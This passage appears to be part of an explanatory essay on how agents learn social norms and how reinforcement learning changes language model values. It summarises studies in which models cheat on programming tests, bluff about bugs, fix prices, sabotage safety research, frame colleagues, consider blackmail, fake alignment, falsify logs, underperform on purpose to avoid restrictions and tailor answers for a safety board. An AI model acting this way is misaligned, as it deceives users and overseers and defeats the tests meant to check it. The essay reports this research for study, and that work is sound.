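In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let groups of agents develop the content of a rule themselves. Each agent could see all the punishments in its group and learned to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It received an extra reward for punishing behaviour it expected the group to condemn, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

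In one game, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. A colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone benefited if the group planted only one. But each agent preferred eating to planting. Half also got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. Agents that learned what the group punished were more likely to agree on a colour, and they got more total reward, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

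Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who did not, the others learned to expect this and joined in. The same process that helped a group to cooperate could therefore also preserve a norm that arose by chance.

The norms were also fragile. The researchers had to stop agents from updating their predictions after a certain point. Otherwise rewards rose sharply and then fell, perhaps because agents forgot how to respond to offences that had become rare. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw did better than agents without the mechanism, but worse than those that knew about every punishment.

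Reward and chance determined which norm each group adopted, but the designers built in the desire to punish in line with the group. Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents, passed them on as the population changed, and converged on shared rules even when they started with none. These agents already had a tendency to comply, so the experiments don't explain why an agent would want to follow a rule.

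*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that people mostly do what someone like them would do in a similar situation, rather than adding up the rewards of each option. The theory draws heavily on the ideas of Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the poisonous-berry study. It holds that sanctions help determine which patterns of behaviour a group treats as appropriate, and that these patterns differ between settings. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service assistant. If the theory is right, a language model could acquire much of its sense of what is appropriate in pretraining, because it learns there how people usually behave in each situation.

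### Names that language models agree on

Language models can also form conventions among themselves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the points from its earlier rounds. No agent saw the whole population, yet the population came to agree on one name.

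The points were only text in a prompt, and no training step changed the models. The experiment therefore shows how models adapt during a series of interactions, given what they learned in earlier training, but not what conventions RL would produce.

The population often settled on the same name in every run. It chose M over Q in all 40 runs, and X over Y and Alice over Bob every time. It chose F over J in 24 of 40 runs, but a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start and the population agreed on it.

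*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that a population of agents can agree on a name that a single agent would be unlikely to choose, which Ashery and colleagues call *collective bias*. Testing one model at a time could miss this bias because it develops through repeated interaction. Political bias may be a more serious example. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports that researchers had found political biases in individual models but had not yet explored how such biases might develop as agents choose friends and revise their opinions.

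Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority could overturn an established name once it reached a critical size. A simple calculation shows how a minority can be enough. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses whichever of two names most of them used, while the committed agents always use the new name. In a large population, a 15 per cent minority converts very few others. At 20 per cent, enough agents meet three or more users of the new name to start a chain reaction, and eventually nearly everyone switches. Real models differ in memory length and have preferences of their own, so the critical size will vary.

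### Who benefits from these norms?

The left-hand traffic, the Hanabi codes and the norm about blue berries did not come from human text, since the agents had never read any. Nobody chose these norms, but people had built the games and the means of punishment. In the naming game, by contrast, the agents brought preferences from their training. A group of language models that kept learning by RL would start with human conventions and could then drift away from them, as the Diplomacy program without a penalty did. A board game is only weak evidence of how fast language models would drift, since they have learned from far more human material.

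A convention benefits those who share it and can shut out everyone else. SearchBot scored almost nothing among six copies of DORA, although the copies had no rule against strangers. Sanctions mainly protect those who can impose them. If the berry planters' field drained a neighbour's water and the neighbour couldn't punish them, no agent would learn to expect punishment for taking the water.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: letting people sanction machines through the same channel that machines use with each other. For example, a driver might honk at a self-driving car, and every car could learn from a shared record of such complaints. This would give people some influence over the norms, as long as they notice the harm and their disapproval affects the machines' rewards. It would work less well for hidden offences, whereas in both berry games an agent's colour revealed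 what it had recently done.

Agents may also learn to suit people because they need human help. Diplodocus learned to play Diplomacy in ways that people could work with because it trained with simulated players who behaved like humans. But its reward was its own score, so it had a reason to help an ally only while the alliance was useful.

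## Has reinforcement learning changed what language models value?

A language model has many human habits before RL begins, including a general reluctance to lie, and RL may strengthen these habits, weaken them or leave them unchanged. In some experiments, RL changed how models behaved in situations very different from those in which they were rewarded, while in others it barely changed the opinions they had acquired in earlier training. The effect depends largely on what the model already tends to do and on what the rewarded behaviour is associated with in human text.

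### Values, skill and style

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and was told to maximise profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. RL might have taught it to do whatever raises a score, or it might have been imitating ruthless traders described in its training text. To tell whether RL was responsible, researchers would have to run the same test on the version of the model from before RL.

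The test should also involve a situation that the reward did not cover, because a value affects what an agent does in many kinds of situations. A model that tampers with its tests during training may have learned only that tampering is rewarded in that exercise.

After RL, a model can sound more certain without valuing anything new, so a change of style can look like a change of values. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers used RL to improve a model's arguments about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging a tournament between the arguments. They found that training can make a model's moral decisions more consistent without improving its moral judgement.

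Skill is harder to separate from values. If a model stops reporting bugs in a program, it may have become worse at finding them, or it may still find them but not report them.

### Teaching a model to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case of this kind. A small language model looks at a computer program and answers either that it is correct or that it has a bug. If the model reports a bug, it must also give an input on which the program fails, which an automatic check can confirm. The model gets a reward of *b* whenever it answers "correct", with no check on that answer, and a reward of *r* for a bug report that passes the check.

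When the program does have a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest report earns *r* only if the model finds an input that works, which it does with probability *p*. RL strengthens whichever answer earns more on average, so honesty should survive roughly when

*pr* / *b* > 1

One of their models found a working input 73.5 per cent of the time before RL. If a bluff earns 1 point and a valid report earns 1.2, honest reporting averages only 0.88 points, so the model should learn to bluff. Raising the reward for a valid report to 1.5 points brings that average to 1.10, and the model should remain honest.

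Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any training run that started with a ratio above 1. When the ratio started just below 1, honesty could still recover, because the model got better with practice at producing valid evidence, which raised *p*. In one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs but recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. In four other runs, the honest answer earned a random reward with the same average at the start, so the model gained nothing by getting better at it, and honesty collapsed in all four.

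The researchers also tested whether a model that bluffed on the logic puzzles still knew the truth. Before RL, they had fitted a simple statistical formula to predict the right answer from the network's internal activity, and it still worked after honesty had collapsed. RL had therefore changed what the model said but left much of its knowledge intact, so a loss of skill doesn't fully explain the bluffing.

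A very large reward for honesty did not produce an honest model either. When the ratio was 3, two programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had learned to favour the answer "buggy", which was honest when there was a bug.

The order of training mattered too. One model trained first under a generous reward and then under a stingier one was still at least 67 per cent honest at the end of three runs. When the same model had the stingier reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered to 47 per cent at best. Two models can therefore end up with different dispositions under the same reward because of what they learned earlier.

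These experiments tested the models only on new examples of the tasks used in training, and the researchers had deliberately rewarded bluffs. The results show that RL can change a disposition within a task, but not that a model which bluffs about programs would also lie about something else.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a spread in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They trained models on programming tasks with flaws that let a model pass without solving the problem. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to exploit the flaws and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. They sabotaged research on AI safety, cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training while trying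 to keep their own aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, *inoculation prompting* worked most reliably. During training, they added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that exploiting the flaws was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat on the tests, but the cheating did not spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

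Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. In the runs where the model discovered cheating, it soon cheated in nearly every attempt.

The researchers then put the model in situations unrelated to programming. In one, it worked as an assistant at a trading firm and learned from emails that the firm would expand AI trading if one more human manager broke the rules. It could frame a colleague by inventing a violation. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misbehaviour. A second AI model questioned it in 101 other scenarios. The researchers combined the results into one score, with a higher score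 meaning more misbehaviour.

Models that had learned to cheat scored clearly higher than before, but models that practised on a repaired version of the tasks, where cheating was impossible, did not. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as those that had never cheated. The difference between cheating with and without permission is hard to explain by the reward, because both groups earned it in the same way.

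One possible explanation is that human-written stories, news reports and discussions of AI often connect cheating with dishonesty in general, so a model that learns to cheat may also take on other traits of a cheat. If the instructions permit the trick, using it is closer to following orders than to cheating. On this account, reward reinforced the cheating itself, and associations from pretraining determined which other traits came with it.

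To test whether text could change the associations, Jose and Stastny used AI models to help write roughly 19,000 artificial documents. These described models that cheat on tests as preferring *consequentialist* answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. Neither reading the documents nor learning to cheat changed the model's moral answers much on its own, but a model that had read the documents and then learned to cheat gave many more consequentialist answers. The reward had nothing to do with ethics, so the connection between cheating and consequentialism must have come from the documents.

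Breaking an old association was much harder. The researchers trained another version on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as useful because it helps developers find flaws. That model praised cheating and defended it in debate. But after RL it misbehaved more than the model that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in its four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it.

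The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and other AI models did the scoring. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested. The evidence that cheating can spread is therefore stronger than the evidence that permission reliably stops it.

A small share of bad examples may be enough to start the process. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) trained models to imitate worked solutions before RL. When as little as 1 per cent of those solutions involved cheating, the models learned to cheat. The habit came back during RL, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who saw only the model after RL might blame the reward for a habit the model first learned by imitation.

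### Three accounts of what training does

Marks and colleagues explain the spread with the *persona selection model*. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say, so it has to represent their goals and personalities. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. If the examples show the assistant secretly putting security flaws in people's programs, the assistant is more likely to be malicious, so the model begins to play it as malicious in other conversations too.

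Inoculation prompting has been compared to casting a child as a bully in a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully learns to act, even though the words and gestures might be almost identical.

Some of their evidence comes from inside the networks. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after narrow training, researchers found that a pattern of internal activity had become stronger. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, and researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting the pattern. This suggests that the narrow training had brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

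Marks and colleagues also tested preferences before and after this later training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the model would have to work out a simple probability, a task it prefers, and if it landed tails, the model would have to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while the version from before the later training gave each outcome about an even chance.

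The later training had clearly introduced a preference, but it combined imitation with reinforcement, so the test can't show how much RL contributed. The result is also slightly hard to reconcile with the persona account, because the assistant's preferences affected the model's predictions of the user's words.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about RL in general, Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent and does not usually become what the agent wants. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it picks up litter. The reward strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. The robot may end up disposed to collect litter without wanting the reward itself. We therefore can't infer an agent's values from its reward function, and have to look at what training produced in the agent.

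Turner's account fits the persona account well, because pretraining could supply the material that reward shapes. It also fits the cheating experiments, in which both groups of Llama models got the same reward for the same trick but acquired different dispositions.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research start from a different principle, that training favours motives that lead to behaviour that gets those motives reinforced. Many motives can do this equally well. A programming model might pass its tests in order to help the user, to get a high score, or to be released by its developers so that it can pursue some other goal later. All three motives earn the same reward as long as the tests are good. The difference may appear only after training, as with the fitness assistant. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral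 selection model* stresses this point.

Suppose, using invented figures, that concern for the user produces 99 per cent of a model's behaviour at first and a desire for high scores produces 1 per cent. If behaviour from both motives always passes the tests, RL favours neither. But suppose the tests are sometimes wrong, so that the model passes 90 per cent of the time when it acts from concern for the user, and always passes when it acts from the desire for high scores, because it is then willing to cheat. If each round of training multiplies a motive's share in proportion to its success, the desire for high scores would produce more than half of the behaviour after 44 rounds. Real motives are unlikely to be so separate, but the example shows why an inherited disposition can last for a long time under one reward and disappear quickly under another.

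The selection account has gaps, and its supporters acknowledge some of them. It leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. One reader also asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after release, since selection would then never stop.

The three accounts disagree most about the future. Marks and colleagues point out that a Go program trained by self-play pursues its goal without imitating a human character, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. They expect that far more RL could make language models less like their pretrained versions, and the persona account less useful. They had not noticed this happening in 2025, although developers greatly increased RL that year, but they were reporting an impression rather than a measurement.

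### When reinforcement learning changes little

Much RL on language models seems to leave them close to where they started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models the same new tasks either by RL or by imitation of worked answers. The tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions, using software tools and, for a robot model, picking up a can. At equal performance on a new task, the models trained by RL kept far more of their old abilities, even without a KL penalty to hold them near their starting point.

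A simpler experiment shows why. A small network was trained to answer with any even number when shown an even handwritten digit, and any odd number when shown an odd one. A network that already tends to answer "4" when shown a 4 can keep doing so under RL, because any even answer earns the reward. Imitation might require it to answer "8" instead, which changes the network for no benefit. RL trains the network on its own answers, so when there are several good solutions, it tends to find one close to the original network.

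How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers to the new task had moved from its original ones, whichever training method was used. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose imitation examples that were as close as possible to what the small network already did, imitation preserved even more than RL.

They measured skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming, so their results are only indirect evidence about values. A model can do as well as before on a test of general knowledge and still have become more likely to cheat.

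Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured opinions instead in *Value Drifts*. They asked models 550 questions on 11 controversial topics at many points during training, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models were first trained to imitate example conversations, which changed their opinions quickly. On immigration, one model's average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points in less than a tenth of this stage. The shift depended on the examples, since the same model became more supportive of immigration when it was trained on a different collection.

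The next stage, training on people's preferences between answers, usually had a much smaller effect. With PPO, an RL algorithm older than GRPO, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, though 20 points seems too large for that description. They attribute the generally small effect to the training data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same opinions. When they made the two kinds of answer disagree sharply, this training could reshape a model's opinions.

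Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, rewarded opinions directly. They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently, and varied each group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100 per cent. Models usually exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 per cent of the examples came from Democrats, a model might give the Democrats' answer to well over 70 per cent of the questions. Models whose training ended with GRPO exaggerated least, and models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the actual mixture.

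RL was also worse than imitation at undoing a preference that a model already had. A second round of imitation with a roughly balanced mixture made a model neutral, however one-sided it had been. When the training included GRPO, some extreme preferences remained under every mixture. GRPO can strengthen only answers that the model gives. If the model gives the Republican answer 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers will not include that answer.

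Such preferences can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had smaller models imitate a larger one on ordinary tasks that included no explicit questions of opinion, and the smaller models still picked up its political preferences. A developer who copies another company's model for its skills may therefore also inherit opinions that were not selected by any reward.

These results are consistent with the cheating experiments. Bhatia and colleagues rewarded almost nothing that favored one opinion over another, so their training put little pressure on opinions, whereas the faulty programming tests rewarded only cheating. Opinions about immigration are also weaker evidence than actions of what a model will pursue or refuse, since a model could keep all its stated opinions and still learn to hide a failed test.

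### Thinking about the grader

OpenAI has published a before-and-after comparison from the training of o3, one of its commercial reasoning models. While studying o3 with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, OpenAI noticed that the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test of its behaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced these remarks to RL that was meant only to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

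They gave behavioural tests to versions of the model from different points in that RL. The share of answers in which the model reasoned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not been trained on tests of this kind. It also reasoned more and more about how its work might be scored and who might be watching, including in ordinary engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one test the reasoning stayed about the same length while such thoughts became much more common.

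In one scenario, the model filled in a private survey about its ambitions and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. In its reasoning, the model considered giving the board different answers and discussed whether a hidden check would compare the two. In another scenario, it learned that it was taking a test and that a high score would prevent its release. During RL, it reasoned more often about being tested in this version, where it could gain from doing badly, but not in a version where a low score would prevent its release.

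This could be a new skill, since a model that guesses how its work will be scored can earn more reward. It could also be the start of a new goal, because the model sometimes reasoned explicitly about getting the highest final reward. Its behaviour does not show which it is. In the survey scenario, its rate of misbehaviour went up and down during RL but ended close to where it began, while in many of the tests the rate rose or stayed about as high as before. The researchers found no sign of a malicious character like those in the emergent misalignment experiments. They also note that successful cheating remained very rare in this part of the training, so the model was rewarded for few acts of the kind that villains commit in human text.

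The selection account explains the increase most easily, because thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward whatever its goal is. It is also compatible with Turner's view, since a habit of thinking about reward can grow without reward becoming the model's goal.

OpenAI then trained the model further, including safety training, before releasing it. The effects differed greatly between tests.

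| Test | Reasoned about scoring or oversight, after RL for ability | Same, released model | Misbehaved, after RL for ability | Same, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Could do badly on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Could claim to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

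Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell why the numbers fell in the log test, an apparent success for safety training. The model may have learned to keep honest records for their own sake, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about who is checking. Penalising such thoughts directly could make the second outcome more likely. The researchers are therefore using the thoughts that models still write down to develop other ways of detecting such thoughts, while the reasoning is readable enough for comparison.
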